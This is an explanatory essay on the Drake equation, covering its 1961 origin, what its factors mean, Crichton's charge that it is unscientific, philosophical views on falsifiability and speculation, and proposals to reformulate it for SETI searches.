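# The Drake equation and the scientific standing of estimates whose inputs cannot be measured

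## The Drake equation and how it came to be written

The Drake equation is a formula for estimating how many civilisations in the Milky Way astronomers on Earth could detect. The American radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote it in 1961 for a small meeting on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), which consists mainly of looking for radio signals or other traces of technology. In its usual form it reads:

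N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

To calculate N, the number of detectable civilisations, an astronomer would have to know the seven factors on the right of the equation, which range from the rate at which stars form to how long a civilisation stays detectable. In 1961 astronomers had a rough figure for star formation and no reliable figures for the other six. They have since measured how common planets are, but nobody has measured how often life begins or how long a civilisation lasts, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the latter without first finding some civilisations. People have still been putting numbers into the equation for sixty-five years, and whether the results contribute to science remains disputed.

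People who try to estimate the risks of transformative AI (AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did) are similarly short of data. No society has completed that transition, so there are no past cases to show how often it ends badly, and the estimates have to rest on judgement about steps nobody has observed.

### Project Ozma and the Green Bank meeting

In the spring of 1959, the National Radio Astronomy Observatory at Green Bank, West Virginia, began using a new 85-foot radio telescope. In *Project Ozma*, Drake (1986) recalled calculating how far away it could detect the strongest radio transmissions then leaving the Earth. He got ten or twenty light years, far enough to include the nearest stars. Over lunch at a roadside diner, his director approved a search without a written proposal or referees.

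The search cost about $2,000, most of it for filters. Drake tuned the receiver to a wavelength of 21 centimetres, at which hydrogen gas emits radio waves. Others argued that aliens would choose that wavelength, but Drake chose it because an instrument built for it would also be useful for ordinary astronomy, which would protect a young observatory from criticism. Starting in April 1960, he observed two Sun-like stars, Tau Ceti and Epsilon Eridani, each about ten light years away, for some 200 hours by his own later count. He detected no signal from either.

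How much Project Ozma's silence revealed depended on how common detectable civilisations are, which nobody knew. If a million of the galaxy's hundred billion or so stars have one, the chance that at least one of two random stars does is about one in 50,000, and the project's result was close to uninformative. If one star in ten has one, searching a few dozen more stars would probably find it.

In the summer of 1961 J. Peter Pearman, a staff officer at the National Academy of Sciences, telephoned Drake to propose a meeting on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. In *The Origin of the Drake Equation*, written with the science writer Dava Sobel, Drake (2010) recalls that he and Pearman tried to name every scientist they knew who was even thinking about such a search, and got to ten, including themselves. The guest list included the young astronomer Carl Sagan, the chemist Melvin Calvin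 (who won the Nobel Prize during the meeting), and the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison, who had argued in *Nature* in 1959 that radio telescopes were now good enough to pick up signals from other stars. Kellermann (2021), in *20th Century CETI/SETI*, lists the practical questions before them, including whether observing with existing equipment was worthwhile or the prospects were too small to be of interest, and what observations would make a negative result interesting.

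Drake had to write the agenda. He listed what one would need to know to discover life in space, as the items occurred to him, and then tried to rank them, but they all seemed equally important. Then he noticed that multiplying them would give the number of civilisations. His daughter, the journalist Nadia Drake (2014), dates this to the day before the guests were due in *How My Dad's Equation Sparked the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. On 1 November 1961 he wrote the formula on a blackboard, and it served as the timetable, with "seven topics, seven sessions", as Drake (2013) put it in *Reflections on the Equation*.

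Kellermann knows of no formal record or photographs of the meeting, and later accounts disagree on how many people attended. *The Order of the Dolphin*, a history named after what the participants called themselves, gives the number as ten, while Drake remembered twelve.

The Drake equation was in print by 1963, when Sagan included it in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight* (1963), published in *Planetary and Space Science*. Sagan called the method "primarily due to F. D. Drake" and listed eleven people as having attended the Green Bank meeting. There may be an even earlier printing. The equation's first appearance is usually dated to 1965, when Drake's chapter *The Radio Search for Intelligent Extraterrestrial Life* (1965) came out in a book on exobiology, but that is at most the date when Drake himself first published the formula.

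### What the factors mean and why they multiply

- R* is the average rate at which suitable stars form in the galaxy, in stars per year. Drake had in mind "good suns", which shine steadily for long enough for technology to evolve.
- fp is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
- ne is the average number of planets that could support life, per star that has planets.
- fl is the fraction of those planets on which life actually appears.
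- fi is the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves.
- fc is the fraction of planets with intelligent life whose inhabitants develop technology that others could detect across interstellar distances.
- L is the average time, in years, for which such a civilisation stays detectable.

The SETI researcher Jill Tarter explains in Nadia Drake's *Why alien hunters have spent 60 years finding new solutions* (2021) that the last factor, L, is the lifetime of whatever gives off the signal. People often misread it as the time until a civilisation dies out, but the source could go on transmitting after its builders had gone, or stop while they were thriving. L also depends on how good the searcher's instruments are, so two civilisations looking at the same galaxy could correctly arrive at different values of N.

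To see why the product is a number of civilisations, suppose a galaxy forms one star a year. If a fifth of the stars formed over a thousand years have planets, that makes 200 stars. If each has one habitable planet, and life and then intelligence appear on all of these, there are 200 planets with intelligent life. If a tenth of those go on to detectable technology, a thousand years of star formation has yielded 20 detectable civilisations, or one every fifty years. If each stays detectable for a thousand years, the civilisations detectable at any given moment are the 20 that became detectable within the last thousand years.

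Each fraction in the equation applies only to what remains after the previous step. When the fractions are written as ratios, the top of each cancels the bottom of the next, leaving civilisations per year multiplied by years. The equation assumes that stars have formed at a fairly steady rate, since a civilisation appearing today probably belongs to a star that is billions of years old. Sagan dealt with this by averaging over the whole life of the galaxy, which gave about a hundred billion stars in ten billion years, or ten a year.

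N is an expected number, an average over many galaxies that share the same values for the factors, so the actual count in any one galaxy can differ from it. If the factors multiply to 0.1, roughly one such galaxy in ten would have a civilisation at any given time. If they multiply to 20, a particular galaxy might hold 14 or 27.

In lectures, Drake demonstrated that an average can be a poor guide to the typical case by asking everyone present to write down a guess at L. Suppose that of 100 people, 90 write 100 years, nine write 2,000 years and one writes a billion. The mean is about ten million years, and the single guess of a billion accounts for nearly all of it. Drake found this encouraging because it suggested that a few very long-lived civilisations are enough to make L, and therefore N, large.

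That would follow if the hundred slips of paper stood for a hundred civilisations, but they are a hundred opinions about a single unknown average. Read that way, the same sum means that L is probably short, with a one-in-a-hundred chance that it is enormous. The mean is ten million years in both cases. The difference is in what the probability distribution, a statement of how likely each possible value of an uncertain quantity is, describes. It can describe the lifetimes of individual civilisations or the possible values of their average. Users of the equation usually give each factor only a point estimate, a single number with no range, which cannot show this difference.

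### The values of 1961

The table lists the low and high figures most often quoted as the 1961 guesses, alongside those Sagan published in 1963.

| Factor | "1961", low | "1961", high | Sagan |
|---|---|---|---|
| R* (stars per year) | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| fp | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| ne | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| fl | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| fi | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| fc | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| First six multiplied | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
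| L (years) | 1,000 | 100 million | 10 million |
| N | 20 | 50 million | 1 million |

The low values give 20 civilisations and the high values give 50 million, a ratio of 2.5 million. L alone contributes a factor of 100,000 to that ratio, and the other six terms together contribute a factor of 25.

By Drake's account, the participants found that the first six factors multiplied to roughly 1, so N was about equal to L. On that estimate, if civilisations stay detectable for ten thousand years on average, the galaxy has about ten thousand of them. Otto Struve, the observatory's director, ended the meeting with a toast to the value of L.

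These figures are doubtful as history, though. The first six factors in the table multiply to 0.02 or 0.5, so "roughly 1" involves rounding up, by a factor of fifty in the low case. The SETI Institute's *The Drake Equation* states that the participants wrote down no estimates. Sagan's paper, the nearest thing to a contemporary record, has a footnote that puts the bottom of the meeting's range for N at ten thousand, 500 times the low figure in the table. The "1961 values" are probably a later reconstruction. The accounts do agree that the answer depended mainly on L.

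Sagan's column is better documented, and he explained how he got each number. He set ne at 1 by counting two suitable planets in the solar system, Earth and Mars, and halving that number to allow for double stars. He assumed, without being fully convinced, that the planets of double stars have orbits too erratic for life. He set fl at 1 partly because he thought life had probably arisen at least twice in the solar system, though nobody has yet confirmed the second case. For L he saw two extremes: civilisations either destroy themselves within a century of learning to communicate, making N less than ten, or learn to live with themselves and last more than a hundred million years, making N more than ten million. He guessed that at least a few per cent take the second path, and averaged to get ten million years. Unlike Drake's N, his counts only civilisations substantially more advanced than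 our own. Sagan asked his readers to be sceptical and to modify his conclusions accordingly.

### The equation, the inputs and the result

Arguments about the Drake equation may be about the formula, the values someone has put into it, or the resulting N. Much of the later dispute depends on which of these a critic is disputing.

Given its definitions, the formula is very nearly true whatever the galaxy is like, much as a shop's takings equal the number of customers times the average spend. It does rest on a few assumptions. One, which the astronomer Jason Wright raises in Nadia Drake's 2021 article, is that civilisations do not spread from star to star. Another is that the factors do not depend on N itself. Sagan had already noticed that some of them may. In a crowded galaxy, for instance, civilisations might learn from one another how to avoid self-destruction, which would raise L. When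 people proposed extra factors, Drake would reply that the existing seven could absorb them. He included bad decisions by politicians in L, for example. This keeps the formula true, but the more a factor has to absorb, the harder it is to say what observation would determine its value.

Drake described the 1961 values as "almost all just blanks", which the participants had to fill with indirect evidence or what he called "informed guesses". Some of the guesses had a reason behind them. Struve had believed for years that planets were common, because Sun-like stars spin much more slowly than hot, massive ones, as they would if orbiting planets had taken up the rest of the spin. That gave him a prior for fp, meaning a probability assigned before the evidence came in, in this case before anyone had found a planet around another star. Planets did turn out to be common. L had no such support. As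 Sagan observed, the Earth does not supply even one example, since its only civilisation capable of interstellar communication had reached that stage within the last few years and had not yet ended.

Any claim about N is therefore only as good as the worst of the inputs, and Drake knew this. His daughter reports that when she asked him in 2021 for his own value, he told her that it changed each time he thought about it, and that it was probably between one and a billion, maybe around 10,000.

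An objection to one of the three may therefore not apply to the others. The charge that the equation is meaningless, for example, is much stronger against the inputs than against the formula. Defences can be limited in the same way. Drake denied that the equation is highly speculative, on the ground that each event in it has already happened at least once. This is a good reason to think that none of the factors is zero, but it doesn't show how far above zero they are. The Earth would look the same to the people living on it whether intelligence arose on one living planet in two or on one in a billion, but N would differ by a factor of 500 million.

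## The view that the equation is not science

Some critics reject the formula, the guesses put into it and the result. The best-known statement of this view is a lecture that Michael Crichton, a novelist who had trained as a doctor, gave at the California Institute of Technology in January 2003.

### Crichton's lecture

In *Aliens Cause Global Warming*, Crichton (2003) argued that scientists had let their standards slip, beginning with SETI. He said that none of the equation's terms can be known and most cannot even be estimated, so it can only be filled in with guesses, which are "merely expressions of prejudice". He rejected the reply that some guesses are better informed than others, because nobody has any information about how many planets with life "choose to communicate". He concluded that the equation "means nothing", because people can use it to get any answer they like, from "billions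 and billions" to zero.

He took what he called the "hard view" that science consists of creating testable hypotheses. He argued that the Drake equation cannot be tested, "and therefore SETI is not science". He called SETI a religion because he defined faith as firm belief in something for which there is no proof, and forty years of searching had produced no proof of aliens. He also quoted the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, who had called SETI a "study without a subject".

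Crichton conceded that untestable ideas can stimulate thought and that aliens are a good way to teach children science. But he objected that the equation's symbols made it look like physics, which gave respectability to "pure speculation in quasi-scientific trappings". In his telling, most scientists let it pass because it seemed harmless, and this made it easier for them to accept nuclear winter, then the dangers of second-hand smoke, then global warming.

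Some scientists have been nearly as harsh. The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote in 1979, in a passage reprinted on the blog Centauri Dreams, that he rejected "as worthless" all attempts to calculate from theory how often intelligent life arises, because nobody understood the chemistry by which life began on Earth. His claim is narrower than Crichton's and harder to answer. It rests on a specific gap in knowledge and would no longer hold if chemists filled that gap.

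### No predictive power

The astrophysicist Paul Sutter reached a similar verdict in an opinion piece for Space.com, concluding that the equation predicts no better than drawing a number from a hat. He argued that a measurement is worth little until its margin of error is known, and nobody knows the margin for the Drake equation. If someone estimates that half of all habitable planets develop life, nobody can say whether the margin is 5 percentage points or 25. Because the factors multiply, an unknown error in one makes the error in the product unknown, however carefully astronomers measure the rest. "Until you know all of it, you know none of it," he wrote. He added that the equation might also omit an important factor, and nothing in the answer would reveal the omission.

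Sutter also rejected many defenders' fallback argument that the equation at least helps people think. He argued that breaking a big problem into smaller ones is a good tactic only when the smaller ones are easier to solve, and that the ones in the Drake equation are not.

His point about errors is mostly right, but it is too strong to say that one unknown factor makes measuring the others useless. The fractions for life, intelligence and technology cannot exceed 1. Suppose astronomers establish that the galaxy forms one suitable star a year and that there is one habitable planet for every hundred such stars. Then N cannot exceed L divided by 100. If civilisations stay detectable for 10,000 years, there are at most 100 of them on average. Measuring the easy factors therefore lowers the upper limit on N, but it does not raise the lower limit, which matters to someone deciding whether to build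 a telescope.

The historian Steven Dick remarked of the Drake equation that perhaps no other equation in the history of science had yielded "values differing by eight orders of magnitude", a factor of a hundred million. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) quotes his remark and collects published estimates of N, which range from 0.0003 to 100 million, or about eleven orders of magnitude.

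A wide spread of answers does not by itself count against a formula. If people guessed the distance between two stars and their guesses differed by a factor of a hundred million, Newton's law of gravitation would give forces differing by sixteen orders of magnitude, because the force depends on the square of the distance. The spread would come from the guesses rather than the law. The second half of Dick's remark is more damaging: "each scientist seems to bring his own prejudices and assumptions to the problem". Averaging many estimates partly cancels random errors, but it does not cancel errors that follow what the scientists already believed about aliens, so the result reflects those beliefs. *Searching for a standard Drake equation* (2019) makes the same complaint, even though it defends the equation as a scientific tool.

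### Falsifiability and the dispute over string theory

Crichton's demand for testable hypotheses echoes the philosopher Karl Popper, who proposed falsifiability as the mark of a scientific theory. A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a single black swan would refute it. A horoscope with a prediction of "a time of change" is not, because almost anything that happens will fit. Popper reasoned that anyone can find supporting examples for a favourite theory, whereas a theory that rules something out could be proved wrong.

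Physicists have argued over how strictly to apply this test. In *Defend the integrity of physics*, a commentary in *Nature*, Ellis and Silk (2014) applied it to two central ideas in theoretical physics. String theory holds that matter consists of tiny strings in a space with more dimensions than people can observe. The multiverse hypothesis holds that there are billions of other universes, also unobservable, with different physical constants. Some supporters had begun to argue that a sufficiently elegant and explanatory theory need not be tested by experiment, which Ellis and Silk saw as a threat to the scientific method. They asked what evidence would persuade a theory's supporters that it was wrong, and held that if none would, the theory is not scientific. They thought the multiverse did badly on this question because its supporters could offer the same explanation of the physical constants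 whatever astronomers observed.

The philosopher Richard Dawid was one of their targets. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, replied that a theory can earn some trust before anyone tests it directly. He used "confirmation" in the sense of Bayesian probability theory, where evidence confirms a theory if it makes the theory more probable, even slightly. He described three kinds of evidence that might do this:

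- Scientists have looked long and hard for an alternative theory and have not found one.
- Earlier theories in the same field that met the same conditions turned out to be right.
- A theory that physicists built to solve one problem turns out to explain others as well.

These are all observations about how research has gone, and Dawid argued that each suggests only a few theories could fit what is already known. The theory physicists have is almost certainly wrong if a million theories could fit, but it has a decent chance of being right if only three could.

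Dawid acknowledged that no such argument had ever been conclusive in any science, that none of the three carries much weight alone, and that they apply only to theories that will make predictions once physicists understand them well enough. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), the physicist Carlo Rovelli still objected that any theory has "no alternatives" under suitable assumptions, which may be wrong, and that people readily accumulate arguments for what they already believe. He added that string theory does have rivals.

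Even if Dawid is right about string theory, his reply gives little support to the Drake equation. His arguments raise the probability of a theory, but the Drake equation lacks values for its inputs. Alternatives to any proposed value are easy to find. If fl, the fraction of habitable planets on which life appears, is set at 0.5, every other number between 0 and 1 is an alternative. Guesses about how often life or intelligence arises have no record of success, since nobody has yet checked one. The equation has not explained anything unexpected either, because it was never meant as an explanation.

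The Drake equation has another advantage over string theory. Physicists do not yet understand string theory well enough to say exactly what it predicts, but it is clear that finding fl would involve examining a large number of habitable planets and counting the ones where life has appeared. This is difficult because the planets are very far away.

### Where the argument fails

Crichton's first premise was that none of the terms can be known. In 1961, that would have seemed true of fp, the fraction of stars with planets. "There was no data on that back then," Dick told National Geographic (2014). Astronomers have since measured it, and Sandberg and colleagues report that different methods are converging on a value close to 1. Observation has therefore shown that the range usually quoted from the Green Bank meeting, 0.2 to 0.5, was too low, which is the kind of test Popper asked for.

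Crichton could have anticipated this. *Captain Cook, the Terrestrial Planet Finder and the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, an astronomy paper from the month before his lecture, predicted that astronomers would have well-established values for several of the terms within a generation. Crichton treated unknown terms as if they were unknowable. That may be true of L, the time for which a civilisation stays detectable, but his argument required it to be true of every term.

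He was also wrong that a guess about an unmeasured quantity can only be prejudice. Struve inferred from the slow spin of Sun-like stars that planets were common, and other astronomers could check the observation and dispute the inference.

The claim that the equation is "literally meaningless" confuses a formula with its result. The formula is true almost by definition, whatever number it produces, so the question of falsifiability applies to the values people put into it, not to the formula itself.

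The lecture's argument is weakest where it moves from the equation to SETI. Drake's own first search came before the equation, and a search can detect a signal whatever anyone thinks N is. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) quotes a petition in which Carl Sagan and 72 other scientists held that "the only significant test" of whether extraterrestrial intelligence exists is an experimental one. Some signatories had argued that the search would fail, so it is hard to call them believers. One can also drop the equation and keep the search. Gertz (2021), in *The Drake Equation at 60*, proposes abandoning the equation, which he calls a "doodle" that became "almost sacred", but says that only a vibrant SETI programme, and in the end contact, could determine N.

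*Captain Cook, the Terrestrial Planet Finder and the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* makes a better argument against SETI, calling the search "an inherently non-scientific experiment" because nobody can interpret a negative result. If astronomers hear nothing, the aliens may be absent, too far away or using another frequency. A single signal would prove that the galaxy holds at least one other civilisation, but no practical amount of silence would refute that claim. *Searching for a standard Drake equation* proposes the same claim, N > 1, as the hypothesis that would make the equation a valid tool for science, so its proposal has the same weakness.

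More specific claims can fail a test, however. Suppose someone claims that one star in ten has a transmitter that is always on and strong enough for a particular telescope to detect, and the telescope finds nothing at a hundred stars. If the claim were true, the chance of finding nothing would be 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, so the negative result shows that the claim is almost certainly false. How much a negative result shows depends on whether someone committed to a number beforehand.

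### Second-hand smoke and climate

Crichton also applied his standard to subjects other than extraterrestrial life, and those cases are a useful test of it. If the standard also rejects well-supported science, it is flawed.

He attacked the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over its 1993 announcement that second-hand smoke caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among non-smoking adults. By his account, the EPA drew on eleven studies that together put the risk at 1.19 times the normal level, and it lowered its confidence threshold from 95% to 90% because the result did not pass at 95%. He called this "openly fraudulent science" and said that larger studies had since failed to confirm any association.

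Whether or not Crichton had the facts right, his complaint about the EPA differs from his complaint about the Drake equation. The EPA had data, and he thought it had handled them badly. Its claim that exposure to secondhand smoke multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 1.19 is testable, and Crichton himself said that researchers later tested it. The claim was therefore science by his own definition, even if he was right that it was bad science.

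Crichton's case against climate science was closer to his case against Drake. He said that predicting anything about the world a hundred years ahead is "simply absurd", and that researchers had begun to treat the output of computer models as if it were data. Skeptical Science's *Crichton's 'Aliens Cause Global Warming'*, a reply from 2011, answers that the evidence for human influence on the climate would remain robust without any computer models. It adds that the models are used to work out what would follow from various assumptions about population, land use and emissions, not to foretell the year 2100. Climate researchers can also run a model over the past century and compare the result with the temperature record. Nobody can test the Drake equation this way, because the number of civilisations is not known for any galaxy.

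The political scientist Henry Farrell (2004) objected to the whole standard in *Science and pseudoscience*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber. He wrote that Crichton's model of science would exclude most of the major theoretical advances of the last few centuries. He also suspected that Crichton had picked his targets for their politics, which may be true but doesn't show that the standard is wrong.

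Alfred Wegener, whom Crichton praised, is better evidence for Farrell's main point. Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had drifted apart, and most geologists dismissed him for fifty years. Nobody in 1912 could measure a continent moving. It is hard to find a reading of Crichton's testability rule that admits Wegener's idea but excludes Drake's equation. If "testable" means testable with the instruments of the day, the rule would have excluded both. If it means testable in principle, Wegener's idea counts as science, and so does a stated value for the fraction of planets with life.

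Ellis and Silk wanted strict testability for nearly the opposite reason from Crichton. They worried that politicians and religious fundamentalists were already questioning results on climate change and evolution, and that physicists who exempted their own theories from testing would make such results harder to defend. Crichton attacked climate science with the same principle they used to defend it, which suggests that the principle settles little until someone looks at the evidence in each case.

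The philosopher John Norton draws roughly that conclusion in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*. He calls falsifiability the wrong criterion and argues that good science differs from bad in how strongly the evidence supports it. By that standard, the factors in the Drake equation differ widely, because there is strong evidence about how many stars have planets and almost none about how long civilisations last.

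### Numbers with no stated basis

Much of Crichton's complaint still holds when applied to published results. Suppose an author assumes that one suitable star forms each year, that all such stars have planets, that there is one habitable planet for every ten stars, and that a civilization is detectable for 10,000 years. If life, intelligence and technology always arise on habitable planets, N is 1,000. If all three arise on only one habitable planet in a million, N is 0.001, and the galaxy is probably empty apart from us. No observation so far rules out either figure. An author who reports one of them without explaining the choice tells readers which answer he or she finds plausible, but very little about the galaxy. The astronomical measurements in the same calculation make this worse if they make the result look more precise than it is.

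Giving reasons for an estimate, even poor ones, helps readers revise it. Sagan admitted that his value for fl relied on a second origin of life in the solar system, so a reader who doubts that Mars ever had life knows to change that number, and knows what a probe would have to find there to justify changing it back.

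## The view that the equation is legitimate because it directs research

Astronomers who defend the Drake equation often concede that its answer is unreliable, but they value its list of factors. Jill Tarter told Nadia Drake that the equation is "a great way to organize our ignorance", and Sandberg and colleagues quote a version of her phrase as a good summary of how people in the field see the equation. Nobody knows how to begin estimating the number of civilisations directly, but astronomers can begin studying how many stars have planets, and chemists can begin studying how life starts.

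Jason Wright gives a fuller version of this view in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. He writes that the equation "was never meant to be solved", only to help people understand the problem better. He compares it to a Fermi problem, such as estimating the number of piano tuners in Chicago from the city's population and the share of people who own a piano. On this view, people who attack SETI by attacking the equation are treating a rough estimate as if it were one of Newton's laws.

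The comparison with estimating the number of piano tuners in Chicago is limited, because someone making that estimate knows the city's approximate population and could check the result with the Piano Technicians' Guild. Nobody knows even roughly how long civilisations stay detectable, and Gertz observes that the only way to look it up would be to ask the extraterrestrials.

The claim that nobody meant to solve the equation is also doubtful. In *The Drake Equation Turns 50*, an anniversary interview, Frank Drake said he had wanted to understand what governs the number of civilisations and "to see if I could quantify that number". Sagan published a value for N within two years of the equation's introduction. But the defence does not need this historical claim, because a tool can be useful in ways its maker did not intend. Its strength depends on whether researchers have done better work because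 they had the equation.

### Achinstein and Currie on speculation

Crichton judged guesses by whether anyone could test them, but some philosophers have proposed judging them by their usefulness. Peter Achinstein's *Scientific Speculation* (2019) describes speculating as introducing assumptions without knowing that there is evidence for them, even if there is. By this definition, Sagan's guess that intelligence evolves on a tenth of living planets was a speculation. The formula itself was hardly speculative, if at all, because it follows from the definitions of its terms.

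Achinstein also wrote a book on the subject, which Samuel Schindler reviews in *Speculation*. Schindler describes three policies that Achinstein rejects: never speculating, speculating only if one then tests the result, and speculating without any limits. Achinstein objects that the second, which he associates with Popper, does not specify when the test has to happen. This matters for the Drake equation, because people who guessed the fraction of stars with planets in 1961 had to wait more than thirty years for astronomers to find planets around other stars. Achinstein would instead judge a speculation by standards that depend on the aims and knowledge of the people making and assessing it. Schindler complains that Achinstein never makes clear what those standards are. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to defend the equation this way, because meeting the standards counts in its favour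 only if a speculation could fail them.

In *Science & Speculation*, Adrian Currie (2021) proposes defining speculation by its function instead of its lack of evidence. In his sense, a hypothesis is speculative when people put it forward for what it may produce. It might open a new area of research, give other scientists something to build an experiment or theory on, show that something is possible, or link things they already know.

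One of his examples is an animal that disappears from the fossil record at about the time grassland replaced forest. A palaeontologist might guess that the animal could not adapt. The guess connects the fossils to what ecologists know about the spread of grasses, and it gains support if the animal turns out to have eaten leaves rather than grass. Evidence matters much more for a guess that makes this kind of connection than for one meant only to get people working on a new subject.

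In earlier work with Kim Sterelny, Currie had called speculation idle when it "cannot or does not productively direct further inquiry". Productive speculation gives researchers rival scenarios and leads them to look for evidence that would favour one over another. By 2021 he thought this did not explain well enough what makes a speculation good or bad, and he added two considerations. These are the speculation's specific purpose and what he calls the epistemic situation, meaning the aims of an investigation and whatever helps or hinders the people pursuing them. For example, chemists who make new compounds can start from useful ones that already occur in nature. Physicists looking for an undiscovered particle have no such samples and need an enormous accelerator, but they have a precise theory of what they are looking for. Currie thinks different kinds of speculation will suit these two groups.

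He also says it is fair to criticize a speculation if someone offers it as though readers should believe it on the evidence, or if it only reinforces what people already thought. His example of the second case, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Turner, is a museum display of *Tyrannosaurus rex* fighting *Triceratops*. There is no evidence that such fights took place, but people like watching single combat.

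Currie admits that scientists have few explicit standards for speculation, and his definition is so broad that almost any idea could meet it if it stimulated someone. The equation's defenders claim several benefits for it, some more convincing than others.

### Agenda and division of labour

Drake originally wrote the equation to organise a three-day meeting. This required no values, only a set of topics that covered the problem without too much overlap. By all accounts it worked, though some of the credit must go to the choice of participants. Discover's *Drake's Brave Guess* reports that participants could for the first time discuss a subject that had seemed "completely out of reach".

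A plain list of topics might have directed research nearly as well. The multiplication added an assurance that the list was complete, because the seven factors together give N. Drake also liked to point out that no factor is squared or otherwise favoured, so "everything is equally important". Dividing any factor by ten does divide N by ten, but his remark is a poor guide to where to spend effort, because some factors are much more uncertain than others. Halving the error in the rate of star formation, for example, would barely reduce the uncertainty in N.

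The equation also divides the work between disciplines. Drake's guests included astronomers, a chemist, engineers from the electronics industry, and John Lilly, who studied the intelligence of dolphins. Each could contribute to one factor without having an opinion on the others, so a chemist could work out how life began without estimating how long civilisations last.

This works only if everyone defines the factors the same way. Drake gave the example of Jupiter's moon Europa, which has an ocean under its ice. It may be habitable, but creatures there would have no fire and no way to process ores. Suppose there are ten habitable worlds for every hundred stars, nine of them like Europa. An astronomer counts all ten, and a biologist thinking of planets with dry land estimates that half of all intelligent species develop technology. Both may be right by their own definitions, but multiplying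 their figures makes N ten times too large.

Researchers have not settled on common definitions. *Searching for a standard Drake equation* argues that conclusions are hard to compare because different authors use different sets of factors. By Currie's criteria this is a weakness, because the quality of the inputs matters for some of the equation's functions, including linking knowledge from several fields.

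### Teaching

The claim that the equation is good for teaching is easy to accept. Wright notes that each term could correspond to a unit of an undergraduate course on life in the universe, and Drake said the equation now appears in most astronomy textbooks. The values hardly need to be right for this purpose, since a student who changes L from a thousand years to a million and sees N rise a thousandfold has learned something about estimation.

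Classroom values are a little like a fluid that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described in 1855. He treated magnetic lines of force as the flow of an incompressible fluid to borrow the mathematics, and he told his readers that the fluid was purely imaginary. Achinstein calls this a kind of speculation in which truth is beside the point. Chris Haufe, in *Speculation*, another review of Achinstein's book, finds that odd and compares it to asking for evidence that Hamlet was of noble birth. Whether or not "speculation" is the right word, Maxwell's readers knew what was invented. Students get no such warning from a textbook that prints a guess for L beside a measured value for planets without marking the difference.

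The more important claim for the equation's value to research is that it helps people search for extraterrestrial civilizations, since being useful in a classroom does not make it a contribution to research.

### Planning a search

Before planning a search, astronomers have to decide whether to search at all. Wright thinks the equation's original message was that the galaxy could plausibly hold a very large number of technological species. Currie would call this a possibility proof. It requires little evidence, because it only needs values that nobody can rule out. Other values that nobody can rule out give an almost empty galaxy, so the argument shows only that a search might succeed. That was enough to justify a search as cheap as Project Ozma. Wright calls the conclusion profound for 1961 but says it "hardly needs further reiteration" now.

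In the anniversary interview, Drake went further and said that people should use the equation to plan searches, as he did himself. He took N to be equal to L, as he usually did, and put L at 10,000 years, which gives 10,000 detectable civilisations. The galaxy has roughly 100 billion stars, so that is one star in ten million, and anyone designing a realistic search should plan for ten million stars.

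Defenders have this kind of guidance in mind, and it depends heavily on the values used. Drake discussed three values of L in the same interview, and they lead to very different plans.

| Assumption about L | L (years) and N | Stars per civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| All civilisations are detectable for as long as humanity had been by then | 70 | 1.4 billion |
| Drake's preferred figure | 10,000 | 10 million |
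| One civilisation in a hundred transmits for a billion years, out of altruism | 10 million | 10,000 |

Drake found the last result "intuitively offensive" because a few extreme cases determine it. He said he got 10,000 years by taking the geometric mean, a type of average that gives extreme values less weight. But the geometric mean of the lifetimes in his altruism example is only about 83 years, and the formula requires the ordinary mean anyway. His own values for the other six factors, printed alongside the interview, also multiply to 24 rather than 1. With those values, N would be 240,000, and a search would need to cover about 400,000 stars to expect one success. The figure of ten million, which looks like a design requirement, comes from Drake's hunch about L.

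Gertz concludes that trying to solve for N "makes no practical difference to SETI scientists", who still have to search the sky bit by bit. That goes slightly too far, because the equation can at least show that some searches are hopeless. Wright advises searchers to think about L before they look for short-lived signs of technology, such as a catastrophe. Suppose a civilisation's violent end is visible for a year. If the galaxy forms ten stars a year, each with one habitable planet, and every such planet eventually produces a civilisation that ends this way, about ten of these events are visible at any time. A search of a million stars would have only about one chance in 10,000 of including one. This calculation sets all the unknown fractions to 1, so the true chance can only be lower unless civilisations spread or arise repeatedly on the same planet.

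### Gertz's single factor

Gertz calls the equation an "extraordinarily useful heuristic" for the early days of SETI, but says that it now mostly "tends to hinder fresh thinking". Currie's idea of an epistemic situation makes it easy to accept both claims. In 1961 a dozen people with one modest search behind them needed a way to start the discussion. Sixty years later, their successors had planets to study and needed to know where to point their better telescopes.

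Gertz goes through the equation factor by factor. He would replace the rate of star formation with the number of suitable stars, and then with the number of spots on the sky a telescope must search. He makes the second change because a transmitter might be on a planet drifting between the stars, on a ship, or on a probe in our solar system. The Allen Telescope Array in California could cover the sky in 14,000 pointings, which would take 97 days at ten minutes each. At the same pace, the more sensitive Arecibo dish, with its narrower view, would have needed 20.6 million pointings and 392 years. An observatory can use figures like these to plan a search, but it cannot use N that way.

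He drops the fraction of stars with planets because it is close to 1. He replaces the number of habitable planets with a count of every moon, comet, vent and pond where life might start, more than a trillion places in our solar system alone. With so many chances, he argues, life either appears in practically every planetary system or is so improbable that it almost never appears, and he assumes the former because "otherwise SETI would be a pointless endeavor". Intelligence matters to a searcher only if it produces detectable technology, so he absorbs the factor for intelligence into a new one, f_d, the fraction of technological life that is detectable by any means. He absorbs L into f_d too, since a machine may outlast its makers. He ends up with f_d alone, redefined as the chance of detecting aliens each time a telescope points at a new spot, and he admits that only observation could determine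 it.

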